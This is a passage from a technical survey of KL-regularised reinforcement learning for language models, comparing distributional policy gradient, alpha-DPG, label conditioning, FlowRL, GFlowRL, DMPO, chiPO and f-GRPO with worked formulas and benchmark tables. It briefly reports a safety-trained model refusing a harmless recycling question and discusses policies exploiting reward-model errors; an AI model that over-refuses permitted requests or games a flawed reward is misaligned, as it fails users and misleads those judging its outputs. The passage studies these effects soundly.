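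The experiments also covered 17 hard constraints, such as including a particular word or being classified as very positive. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty met the constraints slightly more often, but distributional policy gradient stayed closer to GPT-2 and produced more varied text. Under the very positive constraint, the policy trained with the KL penalty produced the same sentence, thanking readers for supporting journalism, in 4,418 of 10,000 samples.

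This repetition is much more likely to come from a failure in training than from the KL-regularised target. With a reward of 0 or 1, the target can't raise a response's probability by more than a factor of 1/A. That one sentence could therefore appear in 44% of all the target's texts only if it appeared in at least 44% of GPT-2's very positive texts.

### Why a small β can lead to collapse

Dymetman's analysis, from May 2026, examines how this kind of failure arises with an automatic checker. With a reward of 0 or 1, the fraction of correct responses under the standard target is

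μ = A · e^(1/β) / (1 − A + A · e^(1/β))

For the trained model to be right 90% of the time, β would have to be 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. If the base model is already right 90% of the time, β would have to be infinite. Dymetman therefore suggests that developers choose the success rate μ and calculate β from it.

As β approaches zero, the standard target approaches the filtered model. In the mathematics example, the standard target gives wrong answers only 0.01% of the time at β = 0.1. Using the filtered model as the target of a reverse KL fails because a language model gives every wrong response some probability, while the filtered model gives it none. KL(π‖π_filt) is therefore infinite for every language model π. The forward KL averages only over correct responses and stays finite.

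Reverse KL cannot target the exact filtered model, as Dymetman concludes, but a developer can set β to 0.1 to get a target that is 99.99% the same. The more serious problem is how the objective ranks policies that can't match the target.

Suppose one policy keeps both methods in the right proportions but is wrong 0.1% of the time, while another always uses the common method and is never wrong. Losing the rare method raises the second policy's KL from the base model by 0.07, which lowers its objective by 0.00007 at β = 0.001. Errors lower the first policy's objective by 0.001, so the second scores higher. At β = 0.1 the ranking reverses. A smaller β brings the ideal target closer to the filtered model, but it also makes tiny gains in accuracy outweigh large losses of variety.

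Dymetman demonstrated this with three-token sequences from a three-token vocabulary. A sequence was correct if its first and last tokens matched. The policy conditioned its last token only on the middle one, so it couldn't represent the filtered model, which had an entropy of about 2.0.

| β | Probability of the most common sequence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 2.52 |
| 0.2 | 63% | 1.10 |
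| 0.1 | 97% | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 0.04 |

At low β, the policy almost always repeated one token three times, which is correct and easy to represent. Forward KL avoided this collapse, but the best policy by that measure was correct only 39% of the time, compared with about 35% for the base model.

A policy flexible enough to represent the filtered model also collapsed at small β, because early training pushed it towards a single answer. Starting from a solution found at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. This suggests that gradually lowering β might help even when a model has enough capacity.

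These results may not carry over to long responses, and Dymetman presents the mechanism as a qualitative prediction rather than a theorem. If a response has a base-model probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, a policy that always repeats it has a KL divergence of about 230 from the base model. At β = 0.001, the penalty is 0.23, which outweighs a small gain in accuracy. The penalty therefore discourages repeating one text word for word more than it discourages using one method in many wordings. Many recent training runs set β = 0, which removes the penalty entirely.

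### Trading precision against coverage

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use the filtered model as the target but vary the divergence used to approach it. Their method, α-DPG, uses a family of divergences with a parameter α. At α = 0 the divergence is the forward KL, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the reverse KL. Apart from a constant factor, each response has a training score of

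(π_filt(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1

For the later policy in the mathematics example, the scores are:

| α | Common method | Rare method | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 5.25 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 1.5 | −1 |
| 0.999 | 0.0002 | 0.002 | −1 |

At α = 0, training strongly favours correct solutions to which the policy gives too little probability. Near α = 1, all correct solutions get almost the same score, so training does little more than favour correct solutions over incorrect ones, as in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The method changes the path to the filtered model but not the target, though a policy that can't reach the target may converge to a different distribution for each α.

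Here Z is the base model's success rate on each problem, A, and a developer can estimate it from a few samples. Kruszewski and colleagues estimated it from the four solutions already drawn for each problem, and using 128 samples gave no clear improvement. They capped the scores at 10 because training was otherwise unstable at low α. The cap also limits the boost for solutions that the policy has almost stopped producing.

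They trained a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, on about 10,000 problems in Lean, a language whose software checks proofs automatically. They then tested it on 200 other problems. The table shows the percentage solved with one attempt (precision) and with 256 attempts (coverage).

| Method | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 |
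| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 |

A low α gave the best coverage, and a high α matched GRPO. With GRPO or α = 0.999, many medium-difficulty problems became easy, but the model could no longer solve some of the hard ones. On one problem that Kruszewski and colleagues examined, the GRPO model wrote 16 identical proofs.

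The filtered model would solve on the first attempt any problem that the base model can solve at all, so using it as the target can't cause the lost coverage. If a model succeeds less often within 256 attempts than it did before training, the training must have missed the target. This supports Kruszewski and colleagues' view that the target is sound and the divergence is at fault. GX-Chen and colleagues instead blame the target, because they want equally good answers to become equally likely.

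The comparison with GRPO at β = 0.1 best isolates the effect of the divergence, because GRPO's target at that setting is almost the same as the filtered model. The policy trained with α = 0.25 beat it by 1.3 points with one attempt and by 1.5 points, or only three problems, with 256. Most of the gain in coverage over the usual recipe could therefore come from restoring a strong KL penalty. Both policies solved only about 60% of problems with one attempt, while their targets would solve nearly all of them, so the results depend heavily on where training stopped. All the evidence comes from one base model and one task.

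The best α depends on how much harm a mistake does. A failed proof wastes only a little computing time, so greater coverage can justify some loss of precision. For a rule against harmful advice, a developer would probably give up some coverage for precision. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that weaker adherence to a requirement would be more worrying in such cases.

### Asking for the good label

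Developers can also train a conditioned model without importance weights. They label texts by quality, train a model to predict each text from its label, and give it the good label when generating. By Bayes' rule, a model that has learned this perfectly produces each text with probability proportional to its frequency in the training data times its probability of earning the good label. If the texts came from the base model, the result is the base model conditioned on the good label.

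The training loss is the standard language modelling loss. *Quark* (2022), an early method for reducing toxic and negative text, added several reward tokens to the vocabulary and placed one before each prompt. This resembles decision transformers, which learn actions from records of past behaviour and then generate actions conditioned on a high reward.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) put a good or bad marker before each sentence or line of code throughout pretraining, depending on whether its score passed a threshold. Their models had 124 million parameters and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens. Generated text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011 with the good marker, compared with 0.0141 for ordinary pretraining. The same classifier labelled the training data and scored the results, so the test would miss any toxic text the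 classifier couldn't recognise.

Discarding low-scoring documents also worked well, but it reduced general ability more when the goal was to avoid personal information or badly formatted code. A model trained on labelled text can learn grammar and facts from bad text without imitating it later. In theory, weighting each segment's training loss by e^(r/β) leads to the standard KL-regularised target, with the training data in place of the base model. In practice, it reduced bad text only slightly and did more harm to general ability, so two methods with similar targets can give very different results.

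Labelling from the start of training worked better than labelling from halfway through, with scores for personal information of 0.0013 and 0.0018 respectively (lower is better). But prompts written to provoke bad text kept raising the scores over ten rounds of attack, with no sign of levelling off. Labelled training also slightly reduced diversity and lowered HumanEval scores compared with ordinary pretraining.

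According to Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), the software used in the toxicity and personal-information experiments set the probability of both markers to zero during generation so that the model couldn't write them. To add markers to an existing model, it gave each one an initial representation close to the average of the other tokens'.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, replace the markers with written comments. A comment such as "correct but redundant" carries more information than a score of 0.8. Their model learns to produce each response from the prompt and the comment that response received, and a user can then ask for a response that would earn praise. They prove that the ideal result is the KL-regularised optimum at β = 1, with the log-probability of the requested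 comment as the reward. Training minimises the forward KL, which doesn't require calculating that probability.

A second stage asks the model for responses that would earn praise, collects new comments on them and trains the model again. Luo and colleagues report that in pilot experiments the method matched or beat both GRPO and fine-tuning on filtered responses. If the requested comment never changes and the model learns perfectly, each round also changes the target by multiplying every response's weight by its probability of earning that comment. Repeated rounds therefore bring back the sharpening that a single round avoids, and after nine the target is the same as the standard one at β = 0.1.

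### Weak labels and unfamiliar requests

The accuracy of the labels limits what conditioning can achieve. Suppose 1% of a model's replies contain insults, and a classifier labels as good 10% of those replies and 95% of clean ones. Even a model that learned the labels perfectly would write insults in about 0.1% of its replies when asked for good text.

A single round of conditioning is hard to exploit because it can multiply a response's probability by at most one divided by the overall approval rate. If a classifier approves half of the base model's outputs, gibberish that it wrongly approves can become at most twice as likely. Maximising a learned reward with a small β has no such fixed limit.

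The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained on full written critiques may learn to follow them even when they are wrong.

The method is also weak on requests that go beyond the training data. The proof by Luo and colleagues covers only comments that could appear in the data. If no response earned the comment "correct, efficient and compact", the training loss doesn't determine what the model should write when a user requests a response that fits it. Luo and colleagues hope the model can combine what it learned from mixed comments, as image generators can draw a banana surfing on the ocean without having seen one. This may work for familiar qualities in new combinations, but it doesn't guarantee that asking for a better answer than any in the data will produce one.

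## Losses that match a reward distribution: FlowRL, GFlowRL and DMPO

Distributional policy gradient approaches its target distribution by weighting samples, whereas another family of methods turns the formula for the target into a squared-error loss. This approach comes from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which build objects such as molecules step by step. A GFlowNet learns to produce each object with probability proportional to a non-negative reward, so an object with twice the reward appears twice as often.

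### The trajectory-balance loss

For a language model, the quantity to match is π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β). A policy that matches it satisfies Z · π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) for every response. Taking logarithms and moving everything to one side gives a gap:

D(y) = log Z + log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β

The trajectory-balance loss is the average of D(y)² over sampled responses. The version for molecules has an extra factor because several sequences of steps can build the same molecule. A language model can write a given string of tokens in only one order, so the factor is 1.

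If the loss is zero for every response, then π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z. The policy's probabilities add up to one, so Z must be the sum of the numerators over all responses, and only one policy satisfies this equation.

In the drink example at β = 1, Z = 0.89 × 4 + 0.10 × 6 + 0.01 × 2 = 4.18, and log Z = 1.43. Before training, the policy equals the base model, so the middle term is zero.

| Response | Gap before training | Probability before training | Probability at zero loss |
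|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.04 | 89% | 85% |
| Tea | −0.36 | 10% | 14% |
| Nonsense | 0.74 | 1% | 0.5% |

Training raises the probability of responses with a negative gap and lowers the others.

### The same target as the KL penalty

The last column is the standard target at β = 1. Trajectory balance with π_ref in the loss therefore has the KL-penalised optimum as its fixed point, and changes only how training reaches it.

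Descriptions of these methods can make their target look different from the standard KL-regularised one. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents its method as a move from maximising reward to matching its distribution, and its first formula gives the target as e^(r/β)/Z, with no base model. At β = 1 this is preference matching. Before training, however, the method multiplies e^(r/β) by π_ref, which restores the standard target.

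Zhu and colleagues' own analysis confirms this. They rewrite the FlowRL objective as the average of r/β + log π_ref, plus the entropy and a constant. The average of log π_ref plus the entropy is −KL(π‖π_ref), so apart from the constant, this is the standard objective divided by β. They say the entropy term takes FlowRL beyond reward maximisation, but the standard KL penalty also contains this term.

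*Beyond Normalization* describes FlowRL as training towards the KL-regularised optimum. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2025) prove in *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* that trajectory balance with a base model has the same loss, up to a constant factor, as Trust-PCL, a KL-regularised reinforcement learning algorithm from 2018.

When the samples come from the current policy, even the average update is in the same direction as in standard training, because the expected gradient of D² is twice the gradient of KL(π‖π_target), the reverse KL that standard training minimises. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) explains that the squared loss is more useful when the samples come from a different policy, since it can train on those too. Zero loss still implies the same target, provided that those samples could include any response. A developer can reuse old responses, or generate new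 ones on separate machines while training continues.

### What log Z contributes

Nobody can compute Z for text, so each method needs a substitute. FlowRL trains a small three-layer network to predict log Z from the language model's internal representation of the prompt. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, remove the network and average over the group of responses that the policy has already produced for each prompt:

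estimate of log Z = average of [ r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ] / β

*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) had already used a batch estimate in place of a learned Z. Liu and colleagues treat their own estimate as a constant when computing gradients. With this estimate, D(y) is the group's average KL-penalised reward minus the response's own, all divided by β. Training therefore favours responses that score above their group's average, much as GRPO does.

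The estimate can be far from the true log Z. On a problem that the base model solves 10% of the time, with a reward of 0 or 1 and β = 1/8, the estimate averages 0.8 at the start of training, while log Z is 5.7. The error does little harm, because log Z multiplies the gradient of log π(y), and that gradient averages to zero over the policy's own samples. Any value that does not depend on the response gives the same expected update, though a poor estimate makes individual updates noisier.

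This explains the result of an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who replaced FlowRL's learned log Z with random numbers that had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 36.19% with the random numbers and 35.61% with the learned log Z. They conclude that the network that learns log Z contributes almost nothing.

The result was different for the 32-billion-parameter model, where noise scored 44.7% and the learned version 48.4%. The FlowRL scores match those of Zhu and colleagues on every benchmark, so the comparison seems to be between a new run and a published one. A variant called ConstantLogZ reached only 25.3% with the smaller model, barely above the untrained model's 23.0%. In theory a constant should do at least as well as noise, so something else in the set-up must matter a great deal.

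A learned Z can still be useful for choosing training problems. *Beyond Normalization* replaces π_ref in the loss with the policy from just before the update. With rewards of 0 and 1, β · log Z then approximates that policy's success rate on each problem, and the method uses these predictions to choose problems that the policy solves about half the time. Together with a scheme for reusing correct answers, this raised single-attempt accuracy on the AIME competitions by up to 40% relative to FlowRL and 29% relative to GRPO.

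Liu and colleagues also blame the network for unstable training, arguing that it starts out random and has too little time to learn. In FlowRL's public training log, the size of the gradient exceeded one million in 55 of 421 steps and peaked near 10¹⁷, while for GRPO and GFlowRL it never rose above 6.2. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the explosions began only at step 106. Gradient sizes for the version with random noise would have tested the explanation directly, but the researchers give none.

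### Which stabilisers move the target

Long responses make the raw loss unstable, so both methods add corrections. Importance weights adjust for samples from a slightly outdated policy. They multiply the squared gap by a positive number, so zero loss still implies the same policy. GFlowRL also limits the size of the gap at the start of each update. The gap is zero at the target, so this limit doesn't change the fixed point either.

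Length normalisation does move it. Both methods divide log(π/π_ref) by the number of tokens, |y|, and zero loss then gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(|y| · (r(y)/β − log Z))

If every response has L tokens, this is the standard target with β/L in place of β. FlowRL uses β = 1/15, so the effective KL coefficient for 1,000-token responses is about 0.00007, well below the common value of 0.001. FlowRL divides rewards by their spread within each group, so the effective coefficient also varies from prompt to prompt.

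When lengths differ, the target favours longer correct answers. Suppose the base model is right 10% of the time, and half of its correct answers have 1,000 tokens while the other half have 2,000. If β is so small that wrong answers have negligible weight, the target multiplies the probability of the shorter correct answers by 4 and of the longer ones by 16. The longer answers then rise from 50% to 80% of correct answers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a distortion but consider it mild, because lengths vary only modestly within a group.

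Their published formulas have two further problems. First, the estimate of log Z uses the total log-ratio of each response, while the loss uses the average per token. For responses of equal length, the two are consistent only if the policy's KL from the base model is zero, so the software presumably normalises both. Second, the limits on the gap allow larger positive values than negative ones. Liu and colleagues say this lets training push probability up more strongly than down, but with the signs as printed, a negative gap raises a response's probability, so the limits have the opposite effect.

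The limit may matter more in practice than the fixed-point argument implies. The training settings list clipping bounds of 0.2 and 0.28. If these apply to the gap, most responses in a group with both right and wrong answers would have gaps beyond the bounds at β = 1/8. Once a response's gap reaches its bound, π_ref no longer affects the gradient for that response, and the update raises the probability of right answers and lowers that of wrong ones. That would explain why accuracy varied only between 36.4% and 38.2% when β ranged from 1 to 1/15.

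### Mathematics and coding results

The mathematics columns show the average accuracy of Qwen2.5 models on six benchmarks. The coding columns show a 7-billion-parameter model's rating on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and its success rate on LiveCodeBench. This model was distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Method | Maths, 7B | Maths, 32B | Codeforces | LiveCodeBench, 1 attempt | LiveCodeBench, 16 attempts |
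|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.0 | 22.7 | 887 | 30.7 | 49.5 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 38.3 | 1314 | 32.8 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 32.0 | 43.3 | 1403 | 35.1 | 54.5 |
| FlowRL | 35.6 | 48.4 | 1549 | 37.4 | 56.3 |
| GFlowRL | 40.9 | 50.4 | 1646 | 38.6 | 58.1 |

The gains are substantial, but the comparisons are not well controlled. GFlowRL's listed settings use 16 responses per prompt, while Zhu and colleagues obtained the GRPO and FlowRL scores with 8. The two papers also sampled test answers differently. The GRPO baseline looks weak in some results. At 32 billion parameters, it lowered accuracy on the Minerva benchmark from 27.0% to 19.0%.

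*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate test with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in which FlowRL averaged 40.2% on mathematics and GRPO averaged 42.5%. FlowRL's advantage therefore depends on the set-up.

At 14 billion parameters, GFlowRL reached a Codeforces rating of 2048, compared with 1904 for FlowRL and 1936 for DeepCoder, an open model trained from the same starting point with a modified GRPO. GFlowRL trained on the same data as DeepCoder, for 400 steps instead of 600. With 16 attempts at each of 408 problems, GFlowRL solved 257, compared with 151 for DeepCoder. Part of the difference may come from DeepCoder leaving answers unfinished. It failed every attempt at one problem that needs only a few lines of code, and the attempt that Liu and colleagues examined contained no executable code.

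GFlowRL also trained stably in cases where FlowRL did not converge. These included red-teaming, in which a model learns to write prompts that draw harmful answers from other models, and training mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. On the largest of these models, with 235 billion parameters, GFlowRL averaged 83.4% on mathematics after 30 steps, while GRPO averaged 82.4% after 100.

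### Evidence of diversity

The main evidence that these methods increase diversity comes from language-model judges. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rate the diversity of 16 solutions to each AIME problem from 1 (nearly all use the same approach) to 5 (no approach dominates). FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO, which had the next-highest score. In a similar test, Liu and colleagues reported scores of 1.15 for PPO, 1.21 for GRPO, 2.64 for FlowRL and 3.93 for GFlowRL.

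These differences are large, but the judge is not instructed to consider whether the solutions are correct. The 7-billion-parameter GFlowRL model answered about 14% of AIME questions correctly. If the scores come from a model of similar ability, they mostly measure variety among failed attempts. Neither comparison includes a score for the base model, so we cannot tell whether training preserved diversity or created it.

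Repeated attempts at coding problems are a more useful test of variety, since a model with more varied correct approaches should gain more from them. On LiveCodeBench, going from one attempt to 16 adds 19.6 points for GRPO, 18.8 for FlowRL and 19.4 for GFlowRL. FlowRL and GFlowRL score higher than GRPO with both one attempt and 16, but they gain slightly less from the extra attempts, so there is little sign that their solutions are more varied.

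GFlowRL did better than GRPO and FlowRL on an artificial target with three separate peaks in 100 dimensions. After 500 steps, GRPO had converged on one peak, FlowRL's samples were spread almost uniformly, and GFlowRL covered several peaks. FlowRL gave nearly the same result with random noise in place of log Z. In the grid test by Sinha and colleagues, FlowRL concentrated on one region.

### Why results can differ when the optimum does not

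A method with the standard target can beat a baseline that has a different one. Liu and colleagues list a KL coefficient of zero for GRPO, which leaves GRPO without a unique target. But length normalisation makes the pull towards the base model very weak in FlowRL and GFlowRL too, so GRPO's lack of a KL penalty probably explains only a small part of the gains.

Most runs also stop long before the optimum, so the details of each update matter. Removing importance weights lowered FlowRL's average on mathematics from 35.6% to 26.7%, below GRPO's. Removing the limit on the gap lowered GFlowRL's average from 40.9% to 37.0%. These effects are as large as the differences between the methods. Lowering β from 1/5 to 1/15 raised FlowRL's accuracy from 31.3% to 35.6%, so a sharper target helped, up to a point.

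Sometimes the baseline is set up incorrectly. An earlier study reported that KL-regularised reinforcement learning missed some of the target's peaks in a two-dimensional test, while trajectory balance recovered the target accurately. Deleu and colleagues traced the failure to a reward function that gave the baseline a different target. After they corrected the reward function and let the baseline learn from the same kind of samples as trajectory balance, the baseline performed as well. A fair test for language models would likewise use the same effective KL coefficient, reward scale and group size for GRPO and GFlowRL.

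### DMPO: matching within a group

Li and colleagues argue that FlowRL remains prone to collapse because it minimises a reverse KL. Their method, Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), tries to approximate the forward KL using only the responses in a group. For each response it computes two shares:

p_i = e^(r_i/η) / Σ e^(r_j/η)

q_i = e^(φ_i) / Σ e^(φ_j)

The sums run over the group's G responses, and φ_i is the average log-probability of the tokens in response i. The matching loss is the average of (p_i − q_i)², and DMPO adds λ times this loss to the GRPO loss. The main experiments use η = 1/15, λ = 2, groups of eight responses and no KL penalty.

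Neither p nor q includes the base model, so DMPO changes the target. If the matching loss were zero for every group, any two responses with equal rewards would have the same average log-probability per token, whatever their probabilities under the base model. For responses of L tokens, the policy would then be proportional to e^(L·r/η), not e^(r/η) as Li and colleagues say, because the loss uses log-probabilities averaged over tokens. The GRPO term still favours the highest rewards, so the full objective has a different optimum from the matching loss alone.

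The policy could hardly reach zero matching loss. At η = 1/15, for the loss to be zero, a reward gap of 1 requires the average log-probability per token to differ by 15. If the tokens of a right answer typically had probability 0.8, those of a wrong answer would need about 0.0000002, even though the two answers probably share many phrases. In practice, each q_i probably stays near one eighth and the matching loss mostly pushes up the best responses in the group, so it would work more as a second reward signal than as a way of matching proportions.

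DMPO's loss is also only loosely related to forward KL. Li and colleagues chose a squared error because they feared that the gradient of the forward KL could explode when some q_i is close to zero, but its derivative with respect to φ_i is q_i − p_i, which always lies between −1 and 1. The loss also protects only responses that appear in the group. Unlike distributional policy gradient, DMPO does not correct for how rarely the policy produces a response.

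Li and colleagues tested DMPO on optimisation problems such as finding a short route through many cities, where few of the many valid answers are excellent. Their quality ratio compares each answer with a conventional solver's answer and counts invalid answers as zero.

| Method | Quality, text problems | Quality, image problems | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 40.1 | 38.4 | 42.5 |
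| FlowRL | not given | 38.9 | 40.2 |
| DMPO | 43.9 | 43.1 | 44.5 |

On the image problems, the matching loss alone scored 38.5, almost the same as GRPO, so only combining the two improved the score. Li and colleagues interpret this as reward maximisation and diversity complementing each other. A stronger overall training signal could also have contributed.

The evidence on diversity comes from taking more samples. With 16 attempts at each image problem, GRPO found a valid answer 96.0% of the time and DMPO 97.9%, but their quality ratios differed more, at 51.9 and 58.3. This result is more informative than a judge's score because it shows that DMPO's extra samples contained better solutions, though it doesn't measure how many different solutions there were.

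DMPO's entropy was lower than GRPO's throughout training, which Li and colleagues attribute to DMPO's responses varying in strategy rather than in individual tokens. GRPO's responses shrank from about 600 tokens to under 200, while DMPO's stayed near 400, so longer reasoning could account for some of DMPO's better answers. DMPO needs a reliable checker, and when every response in a group is invalid, it cannot guide the policy towards a valid one.

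## Replacing KL with another divergence

FlowRL and GFlowRL keep roughly the standard target but change the loss used to train towards it. A developer can instead keep the form of the standard objective, reward minus a penalty, but replace reverse KL with another measure of distance from the base model, which changes the target.

### How the penalty shapes the target

Most of the proposed replacements are f-divergences. They depend on the ratio u(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y), which is above 1 for responses that the policy gives more often than the base model does. The developer picks a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and the divergence is its average over the base model's responses:

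D_f = Σ π_ref(y) · f(u(y))

The function u·log u gives the reverse KL, −log u gives the forward KL, and ½(u − 1)² gives a version of the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. Another function gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KLs from the two distributions to their midpoint.

To find the optimum, set the derivative of the objective with respect to each π(y) to zero, as in the derivation of preference matching:

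r(y) − β · f′(u(y)) − Λ = 0

Here Λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for u gives

π_target(y) = π_ref(y) · (f′)⁻¹((r(y) − Λ)/β)

The choice of f therefore determines how a reward becomes a multiplier on the base model's probability.

| Penalty | Multiplier | Largest possible increase | Largest possible decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | e^(r/β)/Z | e^(R/β) times | e^(R/β) times |
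| Forward KL | β/(Λ − r) | no limit | 1 + R/β times |
| χ² | 1 + (r − Λ)/β, or 0 if that is negative | 1 + R/β times | to zero |

GX-Chen and colleagues derive the forward-KL formula, in which Λ must be larger than every reward. Λ has no closed form, but one can find it numerically when there are few responses. If the gap R between the highest and lowest rewards is 1 and β = 0.1, the reverse KL can make a response 22,000 times more likely, while χ² can make it at most 11 times more likely.

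Suppose there are only two answers, A and B, and B's reward is 1 higher than A's. The next table gives B's probability under each target at β = 0.1, for three base-model probabilities.

| Penalty | B starts at 10% | B starts at 0.1% | B starts at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 99.96% | 96% | 2% |
| Forward KL | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| Jensen–Shannon | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
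| χ² | 100% | 1.1% | 0.001% |
| χ² plus reverse KL | 72% | 0.9% | 0.0009% |

The same β doesn't mean the same strength in each row, so it is more useful to compare how each row changes from left to right. Forward KL penalises the policy for neglecting A but hardly at all for adding B, so B ends up near 90% however rare it was. The Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69, so at β = 0.1 the penalty can't exceed 0.07, far less than the reward for switching to B. Switching to B is good if B is an excellent answer that the base model rarely gives, and bad if B is gibberish that the reward model overrates. The χ² penalty gives by far the best protection against rare exploits.

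### χ²-preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2025) that KL is too weak to protect against reward-model error. They study offline alignment, in which a developer trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. A reward model fitted to those pairs is fairly accurate on text that the base model often writes, but may be badly wrong elsewhere.

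The χ² divergence measures how far that accuracy carries over to another policy. Define the coverage coefficient C(π) as the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the policy's responses, which equals 1 plus twice the χ² divergence. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

(average reward error under the policy)² ≤ C(π) × (average squared error under the base model)

Suppose the reward model's average squared error is 0.01 on the base model's responses, and a policy always gives one response that the base model gives with probability 1 in 10,000. The policy's C is 10,000, so the reward model could overrate that response by as much as 10. The policy's KL from the base model is 9.2. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty is 0.92, too small to offset an error of 10, while the χ² penalty is about 500.

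Their method, χPO, applies this idea to DPO. DPO works because the optimal policy's probabilities reveal the reward, but a pure χ² penalty can push a probability to exactly zero, and then they no longer do. Huang and colleagues therefore add the reverse KL back with the same weight, which keeps every probability above zero. For the combined penalty, f′(u) = u + log u, and the loss for a pair becomes

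−log σ( β · φ(u(chosen)) − β · φ(u(rejected)) ), where φ(u) = u + log u

χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing log u with φ(u), and also limits the difference inside the brackets. When u is small, the logarithm dominates and the loss behaves like DPO's. When u is large, the ratio u dominates, so a modest rise in probability is enough to account for a large reward.

The resulting target multiplies the probability of any response by at most about 1 + R/β. This limit is tight for text. With R = 1 and β = 0.005, a whole response can gain only about 5.3 in log-probability, or 0.1 per token for a 50-token summary.

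Huang and colleagues prove that, given enough pairs, χPO achieves nearly as much true reward as any other policy that the base model's data covers well. The number of pairs needed grows with that policy's C. For DPO, the number can depend on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent, even when a good policy is well covered. Huang and colleagues also construct a case in which χPO's shortfall shrinks like 1/√n with n pairs, while DPO's shrinks like 1/log n at any β. Starting from 1,000 pairs, halving the shortfall would take about 4,000 pairs with χPO and about a million with DPO.

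The proof assumes that the base model wrote both responses in every pair, that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that rewards and log-ratios stay within known limits. It also assumes that the model can represent the optimal policy and that training finds the best fit. For the strongest version, the developer must also choose β to suit the rival's C, which is normally unknown. The number of pairs in the bound grows with e^(4R), which is about 100 million if the best response beats the worst 99% of the time. The theorem is therefore useful for identifying which quantity matters, but not for deciding how many labels to buy.

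Their experiment used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. The figures are win rates, averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual DPO settings (first row), the two methods are within a standard error of each other. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates a small β and too much training, which badly degrade DPO. This is partly because χPO's penalty is stronger at the same β. Huang and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary, and it doesn't show that χPO beats a well-tuned DPO.

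### f-GRPO: a divergence between good and bad responses

Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, also use f-divergences, but to measure something else. Their divergence compares responses that score above the group's average with responses that score below it, and training tries to pull the two apart. It relies on a standard identity:

D_f(P‖Q) = the maximum over T of E_P[T(y)] − E_Q[f*(T(y))]

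P is the distribution of above-average responses, Q is the distribution of below-average responses, T is any scoring function, and f* is a function derived from f. In f-GRPO, T is an increasing function of β·log(π/π_ref), so maximising the right-hand side makes good responses more likely and bad ones less likely. The weights also correct for how often the policy produces each response.

Haldar and colleagues prove that, with the recommended scoring functions and unlimited samples, each round leaves probability only on above-average responses. Repeated rounds end at the highest reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, one ideal round removes every wrong answer. Their formula multiplies the base model's probability of each correct answer by the same factor, which suggests that the result is the filtered model. With graded rewards such as people's preferences, minority answers disappear. The choice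 of f affects how the model changes during training much more than it affects the end result.

f-GRPO's gains over GRPO in mathematics were small. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on LIMR, a set of competition problems, GRPO averaged 37.4% single-attempt accuracy over five benchmarks, and the six f-GRPO versions averaged between 37.5% and 38.6%. The Jensen–Shannon version ranked above GRPO in all six combinations of model size and training data, while the KL version ranked below GRPO in two. Single-attempt accuracy doesn't measure whether the solutions became more or less varied.

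In safety training with a learned reward, a model trained with GRPO refused even a question about how recycling reduces a carbon footprint. Haldar and colleagues addressed this with a hybrid that adds a loss on fixed preference pairs. On a combined score for safety and general ability, the best hybrid reached 66.3 with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 38.2 for GRPO and 54.6 for the best f-GRPO version. But training on the pairs alone reached 66.1, so the pairs probably account for most of the hybrid's improvement.

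### Forward KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties for reasoning models

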